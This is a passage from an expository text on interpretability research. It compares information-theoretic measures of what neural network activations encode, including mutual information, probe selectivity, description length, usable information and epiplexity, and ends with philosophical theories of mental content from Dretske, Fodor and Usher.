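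Probes do get different results from trained and untrained networks, and from different layers of one network. If a layer is injective, the first part of the loss, H(Z|R), is the same as for the text. Any real difference in loss between two such layers must then come from the second part, which Pimentel and colleagues call the estimation error. A graph of probe loss by layer therefore shows how hard it was for that kind of probe to extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this is what many researchers care about, and they suggest that future work should define "ease of extraction" properly.

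Networks that use ReLU can lose information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a small patch of each layer's input from the layer's output in nine image classifiers. In seven of the nine, the share of the variation reconstructed fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10 and 40% in the last layer compared. When they replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones, the random weights preserved more in some networks and less in others. As Spiridonov and colleagues point out, this measures what a particular decoder can recover, not mutual information. But the results suggest that even where layers differ in how much information they preserve, training doesn't reliably increase that amount.

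### What a finite sample can guarantee

Where the theorem doesn't apply, one might hope to measure the mutual information by collecting enough examples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that there is a low ceiling on what such a measurement can guarantee. They considered every method that takes N samples of two variables and returns a number that is, with 99% probability, no higher than the true mutual information. The method has to work for any probability distribution, so it can't rely on assumptions about the data. For N of at least 50, the number it returns will, with probability at least 96%, be no higher than

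$$2 \ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. A million samples can guarantee at most 32.6 nats, or 47 bits, and a billion samples at most 67 bits. Guaranteeing 1,000 bits would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

This is because you can't tell from a sample how many rare outcomes it missed. If you draw a thousand samples and they are all different, there might be a few million equally likely outcomes or infinitely many, since you would probably see no repeats in either case. A guarantee has to hold in the first case too, so it can't exceed the logarithm of a few million. The 2 in the formula comes from the birthday problem, in which repeats become likely only once the number of samples approaches the square root of the number of outcomes.

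This limit doesn't affect most probing. A verdict with two values has at most 1 bit of entropy, and a part of speech with 16 values has at most 4, both far below the limit. It matters when both variables are complicated, as when researchers estimate how much information an activation carries about the whole input. A prompt of 20 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 contains 312 bits. With a million samples, no method of this kind could guarantee that the activations carry more than 47 bits, even when they carry all 312.

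Nikolaou and colleagues could recover whole prompts because they knew the network's weights and could recompute the activation for any candidate token. An estimator that has only samples can't do this. Assumptions about the distribution can also help. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that can return large values, but it has no guarantee, so a user has to trust that it suits the data.

### The information bottleneck dispute

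A well-known theory of deep learning rested on exactly this kind of measurement. The *information bottleneck*, an idea that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, describes a good summary T of an input X for predicting a label Y. The summary should keep information about the label and discard the rest of the input, which amounts to minimising

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where β sets how much the label matters compared with compression.

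Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that neural networks learn by themselves to keep information about the label and discard information about the input. They trained small networks to sort 4,096 possible inputs into two classes, and estimated both kinds of information for each layer throughout training. To estimate probabilities by counting, they divided the range of each neuron's output, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as the same. The layers gained information about the label in a short "fitting" phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer "compression" phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting and do well on examples outside the training data.

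Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced the two phases with the original code, then replaced the neurons' tanh function with ReLU. The compression phase disappeared. Tanh flattens out towards −1 and 1, so as the weights grow during training, more of a neuron's outputs fall into the two outermost bins. Eventually the outputs are split almost entirely between those two bins, so the binned output carries about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins. Saxe and colleagues also found that compression and good performance on new examples can each occur without the other. They point out that the network itself computed with the full, unbinned values.

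Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made the problem sharper. A strictly increasing function such as tanh never sends two values to the same output, so for almost all weights the original network is injective. The inputs are 4,096 equally likely patterns, so the true mutual information between the input and any layer is log₂ 4,096, or exactly 12 bits, before, during and after training. It can't fall. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimates for the same network approached this constant and the compression phase vanished. (If the inputs vary continuously, the true value is usually infinite, which is no more helpful.)

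A single neuron and four equally likely inputs are enough to show how this happens. Suppose that early in training the neuron's outputs for the four inputs are 0.13, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.92, and that late in training they are 0.13, 0.14, 0.91 and 0.92. The four outputs differ in both cases, so the neuron always carries the full 2 bits. The estimates depend on the width of the bins:

| Width of the bins | Estimate early in training | Estimate late in training |
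|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.001 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Only the middle row shows compression, although the outputs moved into two tight groups between the two times. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimates had been tracking this clustering. They also added a little random noise to every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and able to vary, and designed an estimator with proven error bounds for these noisy networks. In these networks, the mutual information sometimes fell, and it fell when the activations of inputs from the same class moved together. A version with constrained weights hardly clustered or compressed, and was slightly more accurate on new examples (98% compared with 97%).

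The original paper does acknowledge, in a section on "the crucial role of noise", that mutual information ignores how complicated a noiseless function is. Not everyone accepted the criticism of the results, either. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) argues that fixed bins understate compression, and that bins adapted to the distribution of a neuron's outputs reveal more of it, including with ReLU. But this also shows how much the estimates depend on the bins. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of this literature, calls it "problematic, if not futile" to estimate the information about the input in a network without noise. The choice of method still matters in newer work. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), estimates based on binning showed an interpretable pattern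 in a set of image networks, but estimates based on smoothing did not.

One way around the problem is to study networks whose activations are already discrete. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, used neurons that output only 0 or 1, so the mutual information is finite and there is no bin width to choose. The sample size still limits what they can measure. A layer of 20 independent neurons, each on half the time, has an entropy of 20 bits. But an estimate from 1,000 samples can't exceed log₂ 1,000, about 10 bits, because the samples contain at most 1,000 different patterns. Nothnagel and Geiger estimate that the 10,000 test images of a standard dataset are enough for a layer of about ten neurons. Some earlier studies used much larger layers.

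Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four datasets, mostly with layers that small. In a large majority of experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak, but this compression was not consistently related to accuracy on new examples. With one design on images of handwritten digits, networks that retained less information about the input were more accurate (a rank correlation of −0.76), while with another design on images of clothing, they were less accurate (0.86). One explanation they offer is that a layer can lose information either by discarding what is irrelevant or by failing to learn what is relevant, and the total amount of information doesn't show which happened.

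So compression occurs in some networks, but the evidence is against it being the general reason that deep learning works. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to large language models in *Learning is Forgetting*, and found the two phases during the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model. Their method is a softer kind of binning, which compares each activation with 100 random directions and assigns it partly to each. Across 47 models, the ratio of information about the following tokens to information about the preceding ones had a correlation of 0.52 with performance on six benchmarks.

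Conklin and colleagues describe language models as lossy, while another paper proves that they lose nothing. Both can hold because two activations that are close together count as nearly the same under Conklin and colleagues' measure but as different under the theorem. Conklin and colleagues say they don't claim to measure the true entropy of the activations, only a quantity that is useful for comparing models on the same data. That quantity can predict how well a model performs without capturing all the information in its activations. Whether a small difference between two activations should count depends on what will read them, and mutual information doesn't account for that.

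## Limiting how the information may be read out

A message can contain information that the person holding it can't use. In the encryption system RSA, a recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps a second, private key for decrypting them. With a toy public key, the sender might cube the message, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The message 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 = 33 + 31. Every number from 0 to 32 gives a different ciphertext, so an eavesdropper who knows the public key could make a table of all 33 and look up the message. A real key uses a number of over 600 digits instead of 33. The ciphertext still determines the message, but nobody knows how to recover it without the private key in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

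*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses RSA encryption to criticise mutual information as a measure for machine learning. The plain text and the ciphertext carry the same information about whatever the message concerns, but only the plain text helps a reader. A language model's activations may be like ciphertext. The injectivity theorem guarantees that they determine the prompt, but not that anyone can feasibly extract the prompt's properties from them. A more useful measure has to put limits on the reader, meaning whatever extracts the information, such as a researcher's probe or a later part of the network.

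### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the worry that a powerful probe learns the task by itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model that, like BERT, gives a word a different activation in each sentence. The real task was to label each word as one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the labels were random, ELMo's training would not have arranged its activations to suit them, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

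They compared linear probes, which score each label by a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, with small neural networks that have a hidden layer in between:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the most accurate probes had hidden layers even after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity, so researchers who prefer selective probes may miss some of the information.

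Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) criticise the control because "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its control label never changes. The ideal probe for the control task therefore only memorises, which makes it quite different from a probe that has to learn grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting the model reached 74.5% on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but other tests in the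 paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't carry information about random labels, and in information-theoretic terms that assumption is false. Hewitt and Liang give each word a fixed label, so any activation that determines the word also carries complete information about its label. Selectivity therefore compares how easily a probe can extract real and random labels when the activations carry information about both.

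Researchers still use control tasks, and sometimes design them to address a specific concern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched in elsewhere. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

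A control task can rule out memorisation, but not the possibility that the probe relies on a correlate of the target property. For example, a probe on unit R in the film-review model predicts the verdict with 90% accuracy. R is only ever on or off, so a probe can memorise almost nothing from it and would get about 50% right if we gave each review a random label. The selectivity is therefore about 40 points, even though R detects exclamation marks, which merely correlate with the verdict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the activation "genuinely encodes the target property".

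### How many bits it takes to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the length of a message. Alice has a list of activations and their labels. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, the labels would cost as many bits as the probe's total loss on them. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, and Alice has to get it to him somehow. The *description length* includes both costs:

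$$\text{description length} = \text{bits to convey the probe} + \text{bits to send the labels with it}$$

Voita and Titov compute this in two ways. In the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights, using few bits for any weight whose exact value hardly matters. In the *online code*, she and Bob agree beforehand on the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure, so she never has to send the trained weights. Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed, and both of them train the probe on it. She uses that probe to compress the next block, they both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat this for the remaining blocks. If a simple pattern connects the activations to the labels, the probe learns it early and the later blocks take few bits.

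They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger probe than those in the table above, one with two hidden layers. A code that treats all 45 labels as equally likely needs about 5,100 kilobits. The variational code needs far fewer:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
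| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, which suits the random labels, and the probe is more accurate on them than on the real ones. Sending the random labels still takes over 60% more bits, because the probe needs many more weights to store an arbitrary list. Across ten probe designs for this layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight, but their description length was never shorter. Description length also distinguished a trained ELMo from one with random weights above layer 0. For the first layer above the word vectors, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one, but the online code needed 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one.

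Description length makes "ease of extraction" precise, which the argument from injectivity did not. However, it depends on the dataset as much as on the network. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, point out that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows, so totals from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable.

Description length doesn't deal with encryption either, at least in principle. Suppose Bob has a million ciphertexts and Alice wants to send him the messages. She can send him the private key, which is a few thousand bits long, and he can decrypt them himself. The shortest description is tiny, but short descriptions can be very hard to discover, and no researcher would find this one by training a probe on examples.

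### Information for a stated class of decoders

Xu and colleagues put the limit into the definition itself. They begin with a *predictive family* V, the set of decoders that the reader may choose from. Each decoder f takes an activation r and outputs a probability for every value of the property Z. It must also be able to make a prediction with no activation at all, written ∅. The reader's uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that decoders in the family can approach:

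$$H_V(Z|R) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](z)\big] \qquad H_V(Z|\varnothing) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](z)\big]$$

*Usable information* is the difference that the activation makes:

$$I_V(R \to Z) = H_V(Z|\varnothing) - H_V(Z|R)$$

If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear decoders that predict a numerical property with a fixed spread around each prediction, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the property's variation that a linear regression explains. Many probing studies already report R², so they have in effect measured the information that a linear decoder can use.

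A small example shows how the two kinds of information can differ. Suppose every review contains one of four equally common phrases. Unit A is on if the review contains "bad", and unit B is on if it contains "not".

| Phrase | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | off | off | favourable |
| "not good" | off | on | unfavourable |
| "bad" | on | off | unfavourable |
| "not bad" | on | on | favourable |

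The verdict is unfavourable when exactly one of the two units is on, a pattern called *exclusive or* (XOR). The two units together determine the verdict, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it, but neither carries any on its own.

Now let V be the linear decoders. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, such a decoder gives each review a score w₁A + w₂B + c and converts it into a probability that the review is unfavourable. The scores of the two favourable phrases add up to 2c + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores of the two unfavourable ones. No choice of weights can raise one pair on average without raising the other equally, and spreading the scores within a pair only adds to the loss. The best a linear decoder can do is to give every review a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit:

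$$I_{\text{linear}}(R \to Z) = 1 - 1 = 0 \text{ bits}, \qquad I(R;Z) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

(Accuracy would give a different impression. A linear classifier can get three of the four phrases right, by calling everything unfavourable except "good".)

If we add a unit C that is on only for "not bad", the sum A + B − 2C is 1 for both unfavourable phrases and 0 for both favourable ones, so a linear decoder can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The usable information rises from 0 bits to 1, although C depends entirely on A and B and the mutual information hasn't changed. So the data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues count this as a strength, because it explains how decrypting a message or passing an image through a network can make it more informative to a limited reader. By this measure, a layer can represent a review's mood better than the text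 does.

Usable information is also asymmetric. In the example with two units, a reader who learns only the verdict can narrow the four phrases down to two, and a linear decoder can express that. The usable information is therefore 1 bit from the verdict to the units, but 0 from the units to the verdict. Cryptography has more extreme cases. For example, multiplying two large primes is far easier than factoring their product. This asymmetry doesn't identify the vehicle any more than mutual information does, because it only reflects which prediction is easier. In the example, usable information is greater from the verdict to the units, even though the verdict doesn't represent the units.

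Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a family of predictors that isn't too rich, the estimate from a sample is close to the true value, with an error that typically halves when the sample quadruples. Mutual information has no such general guarantee.

One limitation is that the definition depends on whether a good decoder exists in the family, not on whether anyone could find it. In the encryption example, decrypting with the private key is quick, so the family of all quick programs includes one with the right key built in, and the ciphertexts are fully usable for that family. Xu and colleagues get their figure of nearly 0 bits by taking V to be a class of language-processing functions, which wouldn't include the decryption program. The difference hardly matters with linear probes, because training reliably gets close to the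 best one. With large neural networks as probes, a high loss may again mean only that training failed.

### Limiting the reader's data

Pimentel and Cotterell try to capture the difficulty of finding a decoder by limiting the examples the reader has seen. They treat the probe as a Bayesian agent, which starts with prior beliefs about how activations relate to a property and updates them on N labelled examples d. Then they measure how much the activation helps it:

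$$I_\theta(R \to Z \mid d) = H_\theta(Z \mid d) - H_\theta(Z \mid R, d)$$

Each term is the agent's average loss on new cases, which occur with their true frequencies. This *Bayesian mutual information* can be negative. Suppose a unit is unrelated to a review's verdict, but the agent believes the verdict is favourable with probability 2/3 when the unit is on and 1/3 when it is off. Without the unit, the agent gives each verdict a probability of 1/2 and loses 1 bit. With the unit, it loses 0.585 bits half the time and 1.585 bits the other half, or 1.085 on average, so the unit provides −0.085 bits. As the examples accumulate, the measure approaches usable information for the agent's family of decoders, or mutual information if the family includes the true probabilities.

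The experiments gave the probe anywhere from one example to an entire annotated collection of text, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. With very little data, activations from BERT and two related models provided negative information about grammatical relations between words, because they contain so many numbers that the probe found accidental patterns. The simpler fastText vectors helped from early on. For English parts of speech, vectors assigned to words at random did badly at first but slowly approached fastText, as one would expect, since both kinds of vector identify the word.

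The learning curves contain more information than any single accuracy. They only approximate the theory, because exact Bayesian updating was infeasible and Pimentel and Cotterell used ordinary trained probes instead. (An exact Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out the private key from the public one, so limiting the data alone wouldn't protect an encrypted message.) It is also unclear why the number of labelled examples a researcher collects should bear on what a network represents, since the network's later layers learned to use the earlier ones from far more data, over an entire training run.

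### A probe with the same form as the next component

If a claim is about what the network can do with its activations, the limits on the probe can be based on the network's design. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that receives the activations. They apply this to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens. A head uses two learned matrices to give each pair of words a score, then turns the scores into weights. Their probe has two matrices of the same form, but they start from random values and are trained on syntax trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

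An average English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. From each model's best layer, the probe extracted 28.0 bits for BERT, 27.7 for ALBERT and 25.5 for RoBERTa, or 82 to 90% of the total. A more restricted probe, resembling those in earlier studies, recovered at most 23 bits, so an attention head could extract more than those studies suggested. This was not true of an untrained network, so training makes syntax available to attention heads.

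Pimentel and colleagues then looked for syntax trees in the attention weights that BERT's own heads compute. No head matched the trees closely. Perhaps each head uses part of the syntax, or perhaps the heads do something else with the activations. The probe measures what a head *could* extract, which is an upper limit on what it does extract, and Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether the models use the information.

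### Structure and randomness for a bounded observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the reader's running time, and keep apart two quantities that description length adds together. Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimises the total description length, where |P| is the length of a program in bits:

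$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}$$

The *epiplexity* of the data is |P*|, the length of that program. It measures the structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The *time-bounded entropy* is the second term, the bits that still look random to that observer.

A secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips. The Shannon entropy of the output is only 256 bits, since the key determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with realistic computational limits, the output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, in this case almost a million bits, and almost no epiplexity, which is the structure such an observer could learn from it.

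They also trained language models on rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours, and the models had to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row. The starting row always determines the result, so the conditional entropy of the result given that row is zero, but the models' performance differed greatly between three such rules. With rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, so there was little structure and little randomness. With rule 30, they made no progress, which means there was a lot of apparent randomness and no structure. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimates of both structure and randomness were substantial.

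The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. A more rigorous method is 2 to 10 times slower and usually gives an estimate several times lower, although the two methods rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both take too much computation to use directly as a training signal.

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to compare datasets, but they also define a version for predicting one variable from another, which could apply to labels and activations. For a probe, both the length of the best program (its epiplexity) and the randomness that remains would matter. If a property lies along a clean direction, the program is short and little randomness remains. If the activations encode the property in a complicated but learnable way, the program is long and little randomness remains. If they encrypt it,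 the program is short because it doesn't recover the property, and nearly everything looks random. Low epiplexity could therefore mean that a property is very easy to extract or that it is impossible to extract. (The formal definition still permits a program with a private key built in, because it doesn't limit the time needed to find the program. The practical estimates do count training time.) Both numbers are only amounts, and Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

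### Whose reading counts

Neuroscientists have had the same problem with brain recordings. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, write that decoding can reveal information in a format that "the decoder can exploit". *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across disciplines, argues more generally that whether a format is usable always depends on assumptions about the decoder or user. The units for "bad" and "not" carry 0 bits about the verdict for one reader and 1 bit for another. A researcher who reports either figure as what the network represents has to justify the choice of reader.

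The most common choice is a linear probe. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the usual reasons. A classifier's final step is linear, so the network has to make the classes linearly separable by then. A simple probe also has less opportunity to learn the task on its own. Their example of the opposite extreme is a language model attached to a frozen image network and trained to write captions. It is technically a probe, but nobody would conclude from its grammatical captions that the image network represents English grammar.

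In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the design of transformers requires linear structure. Important parts of a transformer pass information on through linear maps, including the step that turns the last activation into scores for the next token. They prove that any feature decoded through such a map must lie in the same subspace, a fixed set of directions, whatever the context. The theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so it can't show that all features are. In a more informative experiment, they trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, using a nonlinear output step instead of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

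This supports linear probes where the next step in the network is linear, and counts against them elsewhere. A transformer has layers between its attention heads whose hidden units could compute the verdict of "not bad" in one step. A linear probe would find 0 bits about that verdict in an activation from which the next layer could read it perfectly.

A linear probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden variables through a network with random weights. With about 100 units or more, a linear decoder recovered both variables almost perfectly. They propose also measuring the reverse, which is how much of the variation in the activations the variables explain. With 1,024 units, the share was about 20% in the random network and 99% in a network they had trained to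 make the variables easy to read out. Six pretrained vision models fell in between. This test is very hard to pass in a language model, because the activations vary with thousands of properties and any one of them will explain only a small share. As Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge, a low share rules out only their strong form of linear structure.

Instead of fixing the probe's form, one can look for the reader that needs the fewest resources to work. Measuring description length does roughly this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether it is linearly decodable, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it, and treats decodability as a matter of degree. This is more principled than allowing only linear probes, a restriction that Pimentel and Cotterell call arbitrary. Spiridonov and colleagues apply a similar idea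 to recovering a layer's input. They start with a linear decoder that they can solve for exactly, then add larger ones to see how much more those recover. But resources can mean weights, examples or running time, and a reader that needs little of one may need a lot of another. These are also the resources the researcher needs to read the information, so they don't show whether the model uses it. Reading the verdict from unit R would take about as few resources as possible, yet the film-review model makes no use of that unit.

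That leaves the rest of the model as the reader. Psychonomic Society's *Opening the black box within the black box* describes a version of this view for the brain, due to Lee de-Wit and colleagues. Shannon's theory measures information sent to a receiver, and they argue that most neuroscience has treated the experimenter as the receiver, when it should be the rest of the cortex. For a neural network, this is the most defensible choice, because it depends on the network and not on a researcher's tools or budget. (A related question arises for alignment maps, which translate activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm: how powerful may the translation be?)

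However, to apply it we have to know which components receive the activation and what they can compute. These facts about how the model works don't follow from any statistics relating activations to properties. Knowing the form of the next component isn't enough. The film-review model's output unit copies Q, but a unit of the same form with different weights could copy R. A probe of that form would therefore extract 0.531 bits about the verdict from R, just as a linear probe would. To exclude R, we have to keep the output unit's actual weights, under which R has no effect.

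Usable information still measures the amount of information once we have settled on a reader, but much of the support for a claim about meaning then comes from the choice of reader, which rests on causal facts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation, which separately require that an activation carry information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task.

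## Choosing the content by the strongest correlation

Mutual information and usable information both measure how much information a state carries about a property a researcher has already chosen. Several philosophers have tried to use probabilities to determine the property instead. If one of their theories worked, we could calculate what an activation means from how often it occurs with different properties.

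### Dretske's requirement of certainty

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed an influential early theory in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s only if

$$P(s \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \mid k) < 1$$

where k is what the receiver already knows. In other words, the signal has to make s certain when it wasn't certain before. The connection must also hold by law and not by accident. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, gives the example of a thermometer. It carries information about its own room, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because a change in the other room alone wouldn't move it.

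Signals usually carry more information than they mean. The sound of a doorbell typically carries the information that the bell is ringing and that someone is pressing the button. Dretske excludes any piece of information that another piece in the signal guarantees, and takes what remains as the content. The ringing guarantees the pressing, so the pressing can't be the content. Cohen points out the awkward consequence that if two facts always occur together by law, each guarantees the other, so neither can be the content.

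This theory gives unit R in the film-review model a sensible content. R copies the presence of an exclamation mark, so when R is on, an exclamation mark is certain, while a favourable verdict is only 90% probable. R therefore doesn't carry the information that the review is favourable, although R and the verdict have 0.531 bits of mutual information. But unit Q, which matches the verdict 95% of the time and determines the label, doesn't carry that information either. Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, objects that probabilities measured in experiments never equal one. By Dretske's standard, no measured neural response carries information about a stimulus.

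The definition also rules out error. Under it, a state has the content that a dog is present only if the state makes it certain that a dog is present, so a state with that content can never occur without a dog. Dretske's solution was a *learning period*. While someone is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure that only real dogs, in good light, trigger the state, and this fixes its content. If a fox triggers the state afterwards, the state is false.

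Critics reply that learning has no clear end, that innate states have no learning period, and that a child can learn what "aardvark" means entirely from pictures, without the word coming to mean pictures of aardvarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a deeper objection. Suppose a fox triggers the state just after training ends. The same fox would have triggered it just before training ended, so the learner may have acquired a state that means "dog or fox". Appealing to the teacher's intention that the state mean "dog" would rely on something that already has content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

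A neural network does have a clear end to its training, when its developers stop updating the weights. But the fox objection still applies. Suppose the training data happened to contain no unfavourable reviews with exclamation marks. If one had appeared during training, it would have turned R on, just as such reviews do afterwards.

### Dogs, foxes and the disjunction problem

The fox is an example of the *disjunction problem*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. If both dogs and foxes trigger a state, why say that it means "dog" and is sometimes wrong, instead of "dog or fox" and always right? Going by probability, the second answer seems better, because whenever the state occurs, "dog or fox" is at least as probable as "dog". Similarly, when Q is on, the review is favourable with a probability of 95%, but it is certain to be "favourable, or unfavourable with misleading wording",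 so Q would never be wrong if that were its content.

Fodor's own theory relies on *asymmetric dependence*. In the version that Cohen presents, a state means X if it meets these conditions:

- It is a law that Xs cause the state, and some Xs actually do.
- If anything else causes the state, its power to do so depends on the power of Xs to do so, and not the other way round.

Foxes trigger the dog state only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped. So the state means "dog", and a fox that triggers it causes an error.

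This gives R the right content again. Favourable reviews turn R on only through exclamation marks, which would turn it on even if they had nothing to do with the verdict. But by the same reasoning, Q would mean a kind of wording and not a verdict, because favourable reviews turn Q on only through their wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with dogs, which cause the dog state only through retinal images, sounds in the ear and so on. If dogs caused the state through only one kind of image, it would mean that kind of image. With many images and sounds, there may be no single cause on which all the others depend, and then the state has no content.

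It is also unclear why the dependence should hold. A suitably placed electrode could trigger the dog state whether or not dogs could, just as a researcher can set an activation directly. The obvious reason that foxes' ability to trigger the state would depend on dogs' ability to do so is that the state means "dog", which makes the explanation circular. The theory also can't distinguish between properties that must occur together. Wherever there is an aardvark there are undetached aardvark parts, so neither can trigger a state without the other. Even where the theory succeeds, it relies on what would happen if a law failed, which we can't calculate from the probabilities alone.

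### Comparing correlations

Dropping the requirement of certainty makes it easy to allow for error. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) observe that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content is whatever correlates positively with it. R correlates positively with favourable verdicts, so it could mean that the verdict is favourable and still be wrong about 10% of the reviews that turn it on. But R also correlates with exclamation marks and with the label the model prints, so these qualify as its content too. Requiring a minimum probability, such as 0.95, would rule out some candidates, but any such number is arbitrary. Marius Usher and Chris Eliasmith therefore compare the candidates with one another.

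Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, uses a version of mutual information for a single pair of events, log₂ of P(r|s)/P(r), whose average over all pairs is Shannon's measure. In the formulation of Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, the state R_i represents S_i if and only if, for every alternative j,

$$P(R_i \mid S_i) > P(R_i \mid S_j) \quad\text{and}\quad P(S_i \mid R_i) > P(S_i \mid R_j)$$

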